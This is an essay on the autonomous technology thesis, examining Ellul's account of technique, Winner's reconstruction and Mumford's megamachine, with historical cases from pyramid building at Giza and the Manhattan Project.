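# The autonomous technology thesis: Ellul, Mumford and Winner on technology beyond human control

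## What it means to call technology autonomous

The autonomous technology thesis holds that modern technology develops, and governs social life, in ways that no person or institution effectively chooses. This contradicts the ordinary view of tools, in which a person starts with a goal, compares the instruments that might serve it, uses one in the accepted way and judges the result by that goal. For example, a carpenter who wants a shelf picks up a saw, builds the shelf and checks that it holds. Few people have a comparable relation to an electricity grid or a weapons programme, and writers on autonomous technology start from that difference.

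Fear of machines escaping human control is common in nineteenth-century literature, but the fullest statements of the thesis came in the three decades after the Second World War, as physicists looked back on the atomic bomb and computers entered public debate. In *The Technological Society*, Jacques Ellul (1964), who taught history and sociology at Bordeaux, argued that efficient methods had spread into every field of life and now formed the environment in which people live. The book first appeared in French in 1954 as *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Technique: The Stake of the Century").

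The American historian and critic Lewis Mumford went back much further in *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970). He argued that ritual, language and social organisation did more than tools to shape human beings, and he traced modern technology to the "megamachine", his name for a centrally commanded organisation whose working parts are people. Mumford had been more hopeful in *Technics and Civilization* (1934), but his outlook was much more anxious in the later work, according to the French edition of the 1934 book, *Technique et civilisation*. Even so, the jacket of the 1967 volume said that present errors were not inevitable.

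The political theorist Langdon Winner came to the subject as a student at Berkeley during the protests of the 1960s. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he took Ellul's book as his starting point, though he called its formulations "idiosyncratic and often flawed".

Ellul and Mumford each wanted a word broader than "machinery". Ellul's *technique* covers every rationally devised method, in any field, that has "absolute efficiency" for its stage of development. It includes lathes, propaganda campaigns and schemes of vocational guidance. Critics found this definition hopelessly broad, but Winner replied that the English word "technology" had become just as broad in everyday speech. Mumford's *technics* covers tools and machines together with the habits, skills and social aims around them. These definitions shape the two writers' arguments from the start. Because technics includes social aims,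 Mumford can call for a return to a more humane technics, whereas Ellul built a single standard, efficiency, into his definition.

### What the ordinary picture assumes

Winner finds three beliefs in the ordinary view of technology: that people know best what they have made, that they control it, and that it is neutral, good or bad only in its use. He doubts all three. Each person understands only a small part of the technologies their life depends on, and outside their own field specialists know no more than anyone else. Large systems have unintended consequences, and their operators have had to build further systems to coordinate them. On neutrality, Winner asks who would call the technologies of the industrial age neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society.

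Winner also thinks "use" is the wrong word for what most people do with large systems. Someone who switches on a lamp has had no part in deciding what the electricity supply is for, how it is designed or how it is run. He calls this *utilization*, enjoying a product at the end of a process. Engineers and clerks join the process in the middle, and hardly anyone follows it from purpose to result as the carpenter does.

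Individuals' ignorance of a technology does not show that it is beyond human control, because institutions may still control it. Most airline passengers cannot fly a plane, for example, but regulators may still govern the airline well. The thesis therefore needs a further claim, which *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) draws from Ellul and Winner, that inventors, managers, officials and politicians also understand and control only fragments of technical systems, and that these systems limit the state more than the state controls them. This is a claim about how particular institutions work, and it may be true of only some of them.

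The word "autonomy" comes from moral and political thought, where it means self-government. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when outside laws rule it. Winner observes that human will is the outside law that ought to rule technology, so calling technology autonomous also casts doubt on human freedom. Ellul accepts this consequence, writing that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

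This treats control as something that either people or technology must have, and overlooks the possibility that *other people* have it. Karl Marx described the nineteenth-century factory as a mechanical monster with workers for appendages, and Winner credits him with the first coherent theory of autonomous technology. But Marx thought control had only passed to the capitalist class. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, made the same objection to talk of runaway weapons: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." The reply Winner draws from Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse is that those at the top are comfortable but do not set the course, because anyone who replaced them would have to follow the same one. The dispute depends on whether someone with different aims could have taken their position, acted on those aims and kept the position. Where someone could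 have, the trouble lies with whoever is in charge, and talk of autonomous technology obscures their responsibility.

### People at every step

Winner says that none of the authors he discusses believes technology has become completely independent of human wants, political decisions or individual choices. Even in the work of Ellul, whom he places at the extreme, people desire, think, decide and act at each stage. When Winner compares the loss of control to a failure of steering, he means that the car still has a driver, but that the relation between the two sometimes differs from what the ordinary picture of tools would lead one to expect. The political theorist George Kateb mocked the idea that machines will develop a will of their own and turn their makers into servants. These authors do not hold that view, though Ellul invites the mockery by constantly writing of what technique "pursues"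 and "tolerates".

Ellul also made his forecast conditional: things will go as he describes unless people pull themselves together and assert themselves, or an unforeseen event intervenes. Yet in the last chapter of the same book he calls it vanity to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world. Winner reconciles the two statements by reading Ellul and the other critics as treating human freedom as a real possibility that people have left unused. This charitable reading makes the thesis a claim about the present state of affairs, which events could overturn.

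Supporters of industry said much the same as its critics. Clark Kerr, an economist who welcomed industrialisation, wrote that "there is no turning back" from it. Other scholars of the period replied that industrialisation was always the work of industrialists, people such as James Watt who made decisions. Winner noticed that many writers held both views. He proposed examining two ways in which people might lack control. At some points in technical change, no one's will may guide the result. People's attachment to technical change may also have weakened their ability to choose anything else, so that they are free only to choose the next technical step.

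### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that technology is out of control may mean that people don't choose how it develops, that it shapes society, or that people's goals change to suit it. Writers often treat these claims as one, but the example of the car shows that each could be true without the others.

Suppose car makers, each afraid of losing buyers to the others, add weight and power every year until they all sell a vehicle that none of them set out to build. Development has escaped human choice in this case, but it has not changed towns or what drivers want, which is still a way to get to work.

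Suppose that a parliament debates a motorway plan, foresees that households will move to the outskirts and shops will follow, and votes for the plan because it wants these changes. The car then reshapes society as parliament intended, while the residents still want homes, company and a short journey. Francis Bacon held a view of this kind in the seventeenth century. He thought that printing, gunpowder and the magnet had changed the world more than any empire had, and he took such inventions as proof of growing human dominion.

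Winner illustrates the claim about ends with the desire to move about, which becomes the desire to possess a car. He calls this adjustment of ends to means reverse adaptation. It could happen in a town that still has its trams and old streets, and whose council could still ban cars. This change in ends is separate from a change in society only if "society" means arrangements such as housing, work and law, because society in a broader sense also changes when enough people come to want different things.

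The three are harder to distinguish in real places. Hanks and Hanks point out that once people live in scattered single-family houses, far from shops, jobs and schools, some kinds of transport become rational and others, such as subways, do not. A resident of such a suburb who wants a car may have the same final ends as their grandparents and simply live further from the shops. Evidence that technology has shaped a town can therefore be mistaken for evidence that it has changed what people want.

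### Autonomy and determinism

Technological determinism is the claim that technology is the main cause of social change. Strong forms add that technology follows its own internal logic, which is where determinism overlaps with the autonomy thesis. Winner reduces determinism to two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of change in society. Both hypotheses concern technology's effects, whereas the autonomy thesis concerns what governs technology's own course. Someone can rate the effects very highly and still believe that people are in command, as Bacon did.

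Few scholars have defended determinism outright. The anthropologist Leslie White did, dividing culture into three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems above it and philosophies on top, each dependent on those below. The usual objection is that nobody can isolate one cause among climate, religion, markets, population and other factors, and that the upper layers also influence technology, as Japanese traditions have shaped Japanese tools. In antiquity, Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, which together contained the basic elements of a railway. But the engine remained a toy, and the cart was used to wheel gods onto the stage. This does not refute White, because a prototype is not yet a technical base, but something besides invention evidently decides whether an invention will matter.

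According to *Reframing Technocracy*, on the technology blog The Frailest Thing, Ellul rejected the label of determinist. He cited ancient Greece and medieval Europe as societies that had kept technique subordinate to independent ends. In his account, the modern West lost that restraint partly because individualism dissolved the institutions between the individual and society, leaving a population that technique could mould. A social change thus freed technology, whereas a determinist would expect technology to cause the social change. Once freed, however, Ellul's technique advances much as a strong determinist would predict, and Winner speaks of "an ironic determinism" in which people freely enter a process whose direction they no longer affect.

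Writers on this subject don't all use "determinism" in the same way. Hanks and Hanks also treat autonomy and determinism as separate theses in Ellul, but they use "determinism" to mean a condition in which efficiency has taken over what it is to be human. That meaning is closer to the claim about changed ends than to either of Winner's hypotheses.

### From a thesis to mechanisms

Winner's *Autonomous Technology* needs some care as a source because it reconstructs other writers' arguments as well as making his own. Its central chapters assemble a single theory from Mumford, Ellul, Marcuse and several others, including Oswald Spengler and Karl Jaspers, and Winner says that he extends and clarifies their arguments where that seems useful. He says that whether he personally believes technology is out of control depends on which part of the theme one has in mind. A sentence in the book may report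 Ellul's view, state the combined theory or give Winner's own opinion, and evidence against one of these may not count against the others.

Winner also acknowledges a defect in Ellul's argument. Ellul counts even planning and public opinion, which look like possible restraints on technical advance, as products of technique. Winner compares the book to a hall of mirrors with no way out and says that its arguments resist every contrary example. Because no case could refute such a thesis, no historical case can support it either.

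A second complaint concerns grammar. In a 2010 article that The Frailest Thing discusses, the historian Leo Marx warned that treating "technology" as an agent conceals the relations between people that bring change about: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Winner had already defended Ellul on this point by pointing out that social scientists write about "society" and "bureaucracy" in the same way. This is a fair defence of the wording, but a sentence with "bureaucracy" or "technique" as its subject explains very little until someone can say who did what.

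Breaking the thesis into mechanisms remedies both complaints. A mechanism here is an account of what starts a process, what happens at each step and who does it, what results, and what would stop it. Suppose a town widens a congested road. The faster drive lets households move further out, their longer trips fill the new lanes, and the council, facing the same complaints as before, widens the road again. Thirty years later the town has spread across the surrounding farmland, though nobody proposed this. A toll should break the sequence, as should refusing building permits at the edge of town. If the council did both and households kept moving out at the same rate, the account would be wrong, and something other than the road would have to explain the sprawl.

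## Ellul: how technique chooses for people

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul gives modern technique six main characteristics. The choice between methods becomes automatic (automatism), new techniques grow out of earlier ones (self-augmentation), and each technique needs others to work (linking). All techniques together form one whole (unity), spread to every country and every kind of activity (universality), and answer to no outside standard (autonomy). The first three are processes, so one can ask who does what at each step. The last three describe the result those processes would have to produce, so they are only as believable as the processes themselves.

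### How the best-scoring method wins

Automatism starts from a goal that nobody questions. According to *Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul's sociology, a technician given such a goal analyses the problem, lists the available means, estimates each one's chance of success and its cost to the organisation, and recommends the most efficient one to a supervisor. Suppose a health ministry wants to vaccinate a country against influenza. If mass vaccination centres cost £12 a dose and local surgeries cost £18, the technician recommends the centres and the minister signs the order.

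In Ellul's view, the minister makes no choice. The figures determine the decision, much as they determine which of three and four is larger, and any other minister would have signed the same order. Ellul expects people to become "a recording device", noting the effects that techniques have on one another.

The officials themselves keep this process going. An official who preferred the surgeries would have to explain to the auditors why each dose cost half as much again, and "patients like their own doctor" is a weak answer when the form records only cost per dose. A firm sets aside habit and personal judgement in the same way when it replaces a foreman's hunches about whom to hire with an aptitude test. If Ellul is right, ministers from opposed parties should sign the same orders. He would be wrong if officials regularly passed over the best-scoring method and kept their jobs.

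Ellul thought automatism had a historical beginning. *Technique and Control* recounts his finding that European books on law, medicine and history from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century had little logical order and showed no search for a best method. Guilds forbade their members to use some of the available innovations. He thought the change came when long-accumulated technical experience coincided with a growing population, an economy both stable and flexible, and a weakening of church, guild and family. Automatism therefore depends on social conditions that could in principle change again.

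### How techniques multiply

Self-augmentation is Ellul's explanation of where new methods come from. Winner reconstructs it as three conditions: people everywhere are willing to seek and use innovations, organised groups work on them in every technical field, and there is a stock of existing techniques to combine. Once engineers had the internal combustion engine, for example, they could build cars and submarines. Ellul thinks the small improvements of many people count for more than any inventor's genius. When a problem is ripe, he says, almost anyone who worked on it would find the solution.

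New techniques also create problems that require further techniques. Ellul describes households that fitted garbage-disposal units in their kitchen sinks, which sent the waste into the rivers. Bacteria can destroy this waste, but they need a great deal of oxygen, so engineers had to find ways to add oxygen to the rivers. The manufacturers, households and engineers all acted deliberately, but none of them had intended to create this need for oxygen.

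Ellul sums up self-augmentation in two laws. The first is that "in a given civilization, technical progress is irreversible." The second is that this progress tends to be geometric rather than arithmetic, which means it multiplies by the same amount at each step (2, 4, 8, 16) instead of adding the same amount (2, 4, 6, 8). Ellul applies the claim of limitless progress only to all techniques taken together. He grants that any single technique may meet a barrier, that a branch may go backwards, and that a society loses some of its techniques when it collapses.

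These qualifications make the first law hard to test. Ellul mentions the sound barrier as an obstacle aircraft had overcome. Concorde's retirement in 2003 ended supersonic passenger flights, but he could answer that this was only one technique. If a whole society gave up most of its techniques, he could call that a collapse. The law then means only that a functioning society's total stock of techniques does not shrink, which leaves people free to refuse any particular one.

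Ellul bases the second law on the idea that techniques combine, so more techniques allow more combinations. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. But if every pair had the same chance of yielding something new each year, doubling the number of techniques would roughly quadruple the number added each year, and growth would be faster than any geometric progression. For growth to be geometric, yearly additions must stay in proportion to the number of existing techniques, so something has to limit how many combinations people try. The obvious possible limits are the number of engineers and the money to pay them.

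Ellul says that economic conditions, social conditions and education no longer determine the progression of technique, and that "the preceding technical situation alone is determinative." Yet two of the three conditions in Winner's reconstruction, the willingness to innovate and the organised groups, are facts about people and institutions. Winner also quotes Donald Schon, a writer on innovation, who concluded that science and technology had both grown exponentially for a century or two. Such growth fits Ellul's law, but a steady rise in the number of paid researchers could explain it equally well.

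Simultaneous invention is better evidence for Ellul. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber found that the telegraph, the telephone, photography and the periodic law of the elements each came from two or more people working independently at about the same time. He thought society had no reason to care whether Alexander Graham Bell or Elisha Gray produced the telephone in 1876, because someone was going to. The physicist Werner Heisenberg reasoned the same way about the atomic bomb. In his account, which Winner retells, he and other German scientists were captives of the Allies in 1945 when they heard about Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was so distressed that the others feared he would harm himself. Heisenberg argued that Hahn bore no special guilt, since Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have found fission a few years later.

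Heisenberg was probably right that someone else would have discovered fission, but that does not mean someone else would have built the bomb, which took an enormous wartime programme that a government had to order and pay for. Ellul himself calls the action of the state the deciding factor in atomic research. He also says that nobody can predict which field the next invention will appear in. If several next steps are possible at any time, something has to determine which one people take first, and in this case it was largely the military budget.

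Winner makes a related complaint, that Ellul fails to separate invention from adoption, as if everything that worked in the laboratory would be used outside it. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) is much more careful about this. He mocks popular writers who treat an experiment with electrodes in a guinea pig's brain as a picture of everyday life tomorrow, and he notes that many discoveries that once looked possible came to nothing because of cost, politics or moral objections. This makes his position more plausible, but it also restores some of the influence that the earlier book had denied to economic and political conditions.

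### Why separate networks join up

Ellul uses the textile industry to illustrate linking, in which one technique creates the need for another. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than weavers could use, which led to the power loom. The factories that housed these machines needed new methods of finance, transport and labour discipline.

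In Ellul's example of electrical networks, companies may build separate networks but end up connecting them because staying separate costs more. Suppose two neighbouring towns each keep a spare generator in case one of their own breaks down. If breakdowns rarely happen in both towns at once, a line between them lets them share one spare, and both save money as long as the line costs less than the generator. A town that refuses to connect pays more for the same reliability. Once connected, the two must run at the same frequency and agree who supplies power when, so they need a common control room. More towns join for the same reasons, eventually forming a national grid that none of them had planned.

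The causes of linking are clearer than those of self-augmentation because the penalty for staying out is visible. People can also refuse to link. Utilities in Texas kept their grid largely separate from those of neighbouring states for decades, mainly to avoid federal regulation. Texans suffered part of the penalty in the winter storm of February 2021, when the state could import very little power during long blackouts. Ellul was right that separation carries a penalty, but the Texan utilities had reasons to accept it and were able to do so.

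Ellul goes further and claims that techniques form a single whole from which nobody can remove the bad parts. He criticises Mumford for admiring the printing press while deploring the vulgarity of the newspapers it printed. In Ellul's view, the vulgar content has a technical function, because it gives people the satisfactions they need to put up with living among machines. He says that a high-minded press would either go unread or stir up revolt against technical society. He gives no evidence, and serious newspapers have found readers without causing revolts.

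Ellul also rejects the common view that technique is harmless and only its use is good or bad. He says that someone who runs over a neighbour has committed a crime, not made a technical use of the car, because a technique already includes the one best way of using it. This is true by his definition of technique, but it does not establish whether people could design cars, roads or newspapers differently.

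Ellul's claim about atomic energy is easier to check. He says that any country that encourages atomic research must pass through the stage of the bomb, because a bomb is by far the simplest use of atomic energy. Canada took part in the wartime research and went on to build power reactors without making a bomb of its own. Ellul could reply that humanity as a whole had already passed through that stage. This may preserve his view that technique is a unified whole, but he would have to accept that a single country can adopt some parts without others.

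Universality and autonomy complete the list. Ellul uses "universality" to mean that technique spreads across the world and enters every activity, including medicine, teaching, advertising and counselling, which he groups under "human technique". He uses "autonomy" to mean that economic, political and moral judgements no longer restrain it. In his view, even the moral conversion of the technicians would change nothing, because they would merely "cease to be good technicians." But an engineer who refuses to cut a safety margin is still an engineer, and whether the employer can find a less scrupulous one depends on licensing rules, professional bodies and the courts.

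### A system without feedback

By the time he wrote *The Technological System* (published in French in 1977), Ellul no longer thought "technological society" was an adequate description. He said that technique had become a system, in which a change in one technique forces changes in others. He takes an example from Georges Seurat, a French writer on technology transfer. In the old factory, each group of machines had its own workshop, and stocks of parts between the workshops kept one group's breakdown from stopping the next. In the new factory, a single large machine performs each stage and feeds the next one directly, while computers send information from every stage to a central control room. A mistake or a strike can now stop the whole factory. Automatism helps explain the change in design, since one new machine does the work of two old ones and costs less to buy and run.

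Ellul adds that this system has become people's environment, which they now study as earlier people studied forests and animals, to survive in it and get what they can from it. He compares its growth to a cancer feeding on older tissue, because technique draws its resources from nature and society while destroying both as places to live. He admits that careful planning had made Stockholm an agreeable city, but he thought he noticed some anxiety there, as though people were wondering what was left to hope for. He offers no evidence that the Swedes shared this impression.

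Ellul's most useful addition is his claim that the technological system lacks feedback. A thermostat has feedback because it measures a room's temperature and turns the heating down when the room gets too warm, which corrects the error at its source. Ellul argues that when a technique causes harm, people usually leave it in place and add another technique to deal with the consequences. In the kitchen-sink example from his earlier book, for instance, households kept their disposal units while engineers went to work on the rivers.

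The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample to the claim that the technological system has no feedback. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that were damaging the ozone layer, and they later agreed to phase them out. Scientists had detected the harm, and governments acted on their warning by correcting the problem at its source. Ellul could say that this feedback came from outside the technological system, but it was still strong enough to correct the system. Later events support him more. Manufacturers turned to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those as well. The correction worked, but it came late and created a new problem. The feedback in this case is better described as weak and slow than as absent, and the difference matters because people can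 strengthen weak feedback.

*The Technological Bluff* (1988) moves the emphasis from technique to what people say about it. Ellul used "technology" to mean discourse about technique, and in the earlier book he had complained that French intellectuals, imitating English usage, used the word for technique itself. The "technological bluff" is therefore in the discourse. In Ellul's account, experts, advertisers and politicians present every difficulty as one that technical progress will solve, and the public comes to see no other kind of solution. He also stresses that technical progress is ambivalent, in that its good and bad effects come together and it always has some effects that nobody foresaw.

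In Ellul's earlier account, automatism, people adopt a method because its measured results are better, but in the later one they may adopt it because someone has promised results that nobody has yet measured. The method may then turn out to be wasteful or absurd. If that happens often, people are no longer choosing methods for their efficiency, and Ellul's theory needs to explain who gains from the promise.

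### Who decides what counts as efficient

The most serious objection to automatism is that efficiency has no single measure. Efficiency compares what a method yields with what it uses up, and someone has to decide what to count on each side. The ministry's figure of £12 a dose left out the time and fares that patients spent getting to the centre. It also treated every dose as equally valuable. If frail people over eighty stayed at home instead of travelling to the centre, the surgeries might well prevent more deaths for the same money. The ministry could therefore rationally choose either method, depending on what it counted.

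Ellul's examples have the same gap. A disposal unit is an efficient way to get rid of kitchen waste only if its effect on the river is ignored. Seurat's new factory is efficient if the owner measures cost per unit, but an owner who feared strikes or breakdowns might prefer the old workshops with their stocks of spare parts. Ellul comes close to admitting this when he distinguishes between whether a single machine is advisable and whether the whole complex is, and says that the complex must prevail when an expensive machine threatens to wreck it. Someone still has to decide how far the complex extends and what would count as wrecking it, so "the one best way" may hide a choice that someone has already made.

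A defender of Ellul can accept all this and reply that institutions make the choice before anyone deliberates. The form with its box for cost per dose was in use before the minister took office. The technician in *Technique and Control* counts the costs that the organisation will bear, so the comparison leaves out harm to the patients or the river. Ellul notes that town planners have similarly learned to specify how many square yards of green space and how many places of relaxation people need. By the time a council votes, its planners have turned the question of what makes a good town into a list of quantities, and the councillors argue about those. Winner later takes up this neglect of ends in his account of how people's aims come to fit the available means.

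The reply accurately describes many official decisions, but it changes the thesis by placing control with the people and rules that set the measure, and these have changed over time. *Technique and Control* presents Ellul's own account of the nineteenth century, in which factory owners put profit ahead of their workers' comfort, safety and health. Workers objected, and unions, reformers and revolutionaries eventually won shorter hours and a larger share of what the factories produced. A legal limit on the working day changes which method is cheapest, since an owner can no longer make up for a slow machine by keeping people at it for fourteen hours.

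Ellul's further answer is that once the law had passed, the owners went back to looking for the most efficient method within the new limit. And if a council starts to count damage to the river, it will hire someone to measure the damage and set a price on it, which extends technique to one more thing. Ellul described technique as an attempt to "make quantitative what is qualitative", and even a better measure that includes the damage does this. This is a fair point about the spread of calculation, but people who wanted to swim in the river will care more that it is clean than that an engineer used a formula to decide how clean it should be.

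Automatism is therefore a good account of what happens once a measure is fixed and the people applying it will suffer for ignoring it. It does not explain why that measure prevailed over others or show that people cannot reconsider the choice. It does suggest why they seldom try, since each official encounters the measure as part of the job and usually nobody is responsible for changing it.

### A cause or a pattern

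Ellul writes as though technique itself acted. Winner traces this habit to Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, who held that a society is more than the sum of its members and that the cause of a social fact lies in earlier social facts. In his study of suicide, for example, each person had private reasons, but a country's suicide rate stayed fairly steady from year to year. Durkheim explained the differences between rates by the strength of people's ties to family and church. Ellul treats the pace of technical progress as the same kind of social fact. He accepts that individuals act, but says that their actions are "not discernible at the most general level of analysis".

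Ellul explains technical progress by the earlier state of technique, whereas Durkheim explained the suicide rate by something other than suicide. If "technique" is only a name for all efficient methods, then saying that technique made efficient methods spread means only that they spread. Winner raises a similar worry when he asks whether Ellul assumed from the start that individuals don't matter and then presented it as a discovery. He criticizes Ellul only mildly, saying that most critics pick at small errors and avoid the conclusions. But this error is serious, because the conclusion that nobody is in control depends on it.

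Near the end of his book, Winner goes further and says that Ellul writes as if technique had a soul, and that Ellul in some sense means this literally. He compares the idea to Thomas Hobbes's description of the state as an artificial man with sovereignty for its soul. Hobbes's state had a designer, whereas Ellul's technique came to life, so to speak, after millions of people had built and joined its parts. Winner sees a religious meaning in this, that people now worship Mammon instead of God, but he thinks Ellul also intended it as a statement of fact. Winner does not accept that claim. He suggests that people speak of a soul when they lack an explanation, and that they speak of autonomous technology for a similar reason, because what they experience is too complex for them to make sense of.

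*The Technological System* complicates Winner's reading. There Ellul dismisses talk of machines that live and think as "infantile anthropocentrism" and warns that comparing a factory's control room to a brain is only a simile. He says his concept of a technological system may look like a model at first, because he begins by asking whether it helps us understand the facts, but he promises to test it against reality. He also says that no technology, "however autonomous it may be", can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier book's statement that the preceding technical situation alone is determinative.

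"Technique" works better as the name of a pattern than as the name of a cause. The causes are more ordinary, such as the auditor's question about cost per dose, the price of keeping a spare generator, and the military budget. Existing techniques do have an influence of their own, since nobody could have built a petrol-driven car before there was a petrol engine. But they limit what people can do next without making them do it.

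### What individuals can still do

Readers often took Ellul for a fatalist. *Confronting the Technological Society*, published in The New Atlantis, argues that it is unjust to call him a doomsayer and that *The Technological Society* should be read alongside his other writings and his intellectual, spiritual and personal commitments. Ellul was a Protestant theologian as well as a sociologist, and he kept his theological writing about freedom largely separate from his sociological writing about how technique chooses for people.

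In the foreword to the American edition, Ellul says he does not deny "some inner sphere of freedom". He thought people first had to recognise what determines their behaviour, because someone who believes they are already free has no reason to resist. He then asked each reader to look for ways to resist at work, in the family and in religious life. In later writings on ethics he recommended "non-power", meaning the choice not to do everything one can. He also took part in local politics, and in the 1970s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau campaigned against plans to develop the coast of Aquitaine for mass tourism.

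The campaign is difficult to reconcile with the foreword, where Ellul also says that an individual's acts and ideas do not "here and now exert any influence" on social, political or economic mechanisms. "Here and now" leaves open that they might do so later, if enough people acted. But Ellul never explains how separate refusals could add up to a change in the whole, though he explains at length how separate improvements do. The labour movement had done something similar through unions and laws when it changed what factory owners had to count as a cost, but Ellul tended to regard unions and laws as further examples of technique.

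## Mumford: the megamachine and the bargain that sustains it

Unlike Ellul, Mumford could explain how refusal might bring down a whole system, because he thought even the most powerful organisations had always depended on their members' beliefs. He began with Egypt in the age of the pyramids, whose kings had little more than copper chisels, sledges and ramps, yet commanded labour on a scale no village could have attempted.

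### A machine made of people

The Great Pyramid at Giza is 755 feet square at the base, and its sides differ in length by less than eight inches. In *The First Megamachine*, Mumford argued that only a machine could have done such work, and that the machine's parts were people. He meant "machine" literally. The German engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine as a combination of resistant parts that transmits motion and performs work, and Mumford thought a drilled workforce under central command fitted that definition.

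The king supplied the megamachine's authority. Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, traces divine kingship to an alliance between hunting chiefs who exacted tribute and the keepers of an important shrine. Armed men could punish disobedience, but he thought force alone could never have drawn so much work from so many people. The workers also had to believe, or at least not question, that the king acted for the gods. Priests supported this belief by keeping the calendar, watching the stars and interpreting omens. They kept their knowledge secret because anyone who could check their predictions would have noticed the mistakes.

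Officials carried the king's orders further than his voice could reach. Suppose he wanted a granite slab for his burial chamber. His architect would work out the size, a scribe would write the order, and an official upriver would call up men from the villages. Overseers would assign them to the ropes, where each man needed to know only when to pull. Written orders also showed who was to blame if the slab never arrived. The same officials collected grain and stored it in guarded granaries, so they could feed a workforce or let it go hungry. Mumford says a bureaucracy of this kind "originates nothing", because its job is to pass orders on unchanged.

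Mumford put the workforce at 100,000 men, equivalent to roughly 10,000 horsepower, with skilled craftsmen at its core and farm labourers drafted every quarter. He also thought this machine was fragile, and that it broke up like a routed army if the king died, lost a war or lost his people's faith.

This fragility is hard to reconcile with Reuleaux's definition. Mumford describes the workers as parts with no impulses of their own, but workers can stop because they have lost faith in the system, and machine parts can't. More accurately, the kings tried to use people as parts and only partly succeeded. That partial failure weakens the comparison with a machine, but Mumford's hope for the present depends on it.

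### What archaeologists found at Giza

Mumford wrote before the excavations that now provide most of the evidence about pyramid labour, and some of his details were already doubtful. He repeats a claim that the joints between the stones were a ten-thousandth of an inch wide. The archaeologist Flinders Petrie, who measured the casing stones in the 1880s, found joints of about a fiftieth of an inch, which patient masons could achieve without belonging to a megamachine. The figure of 100,000 workers goes back to the Greek historian Herodotus, who lived some two thousand years after King Khufu's workers built the Great Pyramid. Recent estimates mostly lie between 10,000 and 30,000 at any one time. If 25,000 men worked at a time, in three-month shifts, the year's total would still be 100,000, but the workforce on any given day would be a quarter of the size Mumford supposed.

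From the late 1980s Mark Lehner and his colleagues uncovered a town south of the Giza pyramids, with bakeries, storehouses and long galleries that may have served as barracks. Most of it dates from the reigns of the two kings who built the later Giza pyramids. Cattle, sheep and goat bones suggest that its residents ate a good deal of meat. In a cemetery nearby, Zahi Hawass and his team found the tombs of overseers and craftsmen. The skeletons there show the strain of heavy work, but some also have fractures that had been set, which is evidence that these people were not slaves worked to death.

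The tombs probably belonged to permanent staff, however, and are weaker evidence about the drafted farmhands. Egyptian records from later centuries list people who had fled labour service, so the draft was compulsory. Mumford also cites the archaeologist Henri Frankfort, who found very poor graves in a provincial cemetery from the time of the pyramids and concluded that the royal court was draining the country. The workers at Giza may have eaten well because villages elsewhere sent their cattle there.

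Mumford's account of the officials has held up best. In 2013 a team led by Pierre Tallet found the oldest known inscribed papyri at Wadi al-Jarf, on the Red Sea coast. They include the logbook of Merer, an inspector whose crew of about forty boatmen ferried limestone from the quarries at Tura to Giza near the end of Khufu's reign. Merer recorded his crew's movements day by day, and other sheets record deliveries of food. The king's half-brother Ankhhaf ran the port of entry at Giza. This is very close to the chain of command that Mumford inferred from titles and inscriptions. But Merer's crew look more like a ship's company than a set of interchangeable parts, because they were experienced boatmen who stayed together from job to job and also worked on a harbour in the Nile Delta.

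The evidence fits least well with the claim Mumford most needs, that a shattering revolt followed soon after the great pyramids. Kings went on ruling a united Egypt for more than three centuries after Khufu. Mumford's source for the revolt is Ipuwer's lament that the secrets of the temple lay bare, a literary work that survives in a much later copy. Many Egyptologists doubt that it describes real events. Provincial governors had been gaining wealth and independence, and low Nile floods may have caused famine. People may well have lost faith in the king as the state collapsed, but nobody has shown that their loss of faith caused the collapse.

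### Rebuilding the machine for war

In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, Mumford (1970) describes how the parts of the megamachine, which had not operated continuously since the pharaohs, came together again. Absolute monarchs took power from feudal lords and self-governing towns, and the modern state inherited their claims and extended them. Conscription brought back compulsory service on the Egyptian model. The Nazis put the unemployed into a uniformed labour army, and Stalin's terror repeated the worst features of the old system. Mumford admits that the embalming of Lenin and Stalin makes the parallel so neat that it almost looks made up.

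Mumford's chief example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. He casts the wartime president as king and a secret group of scientists as the priesthood, supported by a much larger bureaucracy, army and industry. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling it. The Nation's *Mythologizing the Bomb* summarises the motive as "America made the A-bomb out of fear of the A-bomb." According to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, the weapons programme began in late 1942 under the Army Corps of Engineers, which controlled the technology until January 1947.

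The project fits Mumford's description quite closely. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range, without knowing that they were separating uranium. Like the man on the rope, they did not need to understand the purpose of the work.

The Manhattan Project also tests Mumford's claim that a megamachine depends on belief. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany had no bomb within reach. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. In July 1945 about seventy scientists signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it never reached him. The belief that had started the work was no longer true, but the war with Japan gave people another reason to continue, and rivalry with the Soviet Union soon gave them a third. Mumford expected something like this,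 because he thought a constant threat of war was the surest way to hold a megamachine together.

After the war many of the scientists campaigned for civilian control and got it in the form of the Atomic Energy Commission, which went on making bombs. Mumford wrote that the atomic programme cost 35 billion dollars in twenty years and drew in universities and private firms. He called the result the "Pentagon of Power", after the military headquarters near Washington and five things that strengthen one another: power, property, productivity, profit and publicity. Winner doubted that control had become so centralised, and the American Army, Navy and Air Force did compete to build missiles in the 1950s.

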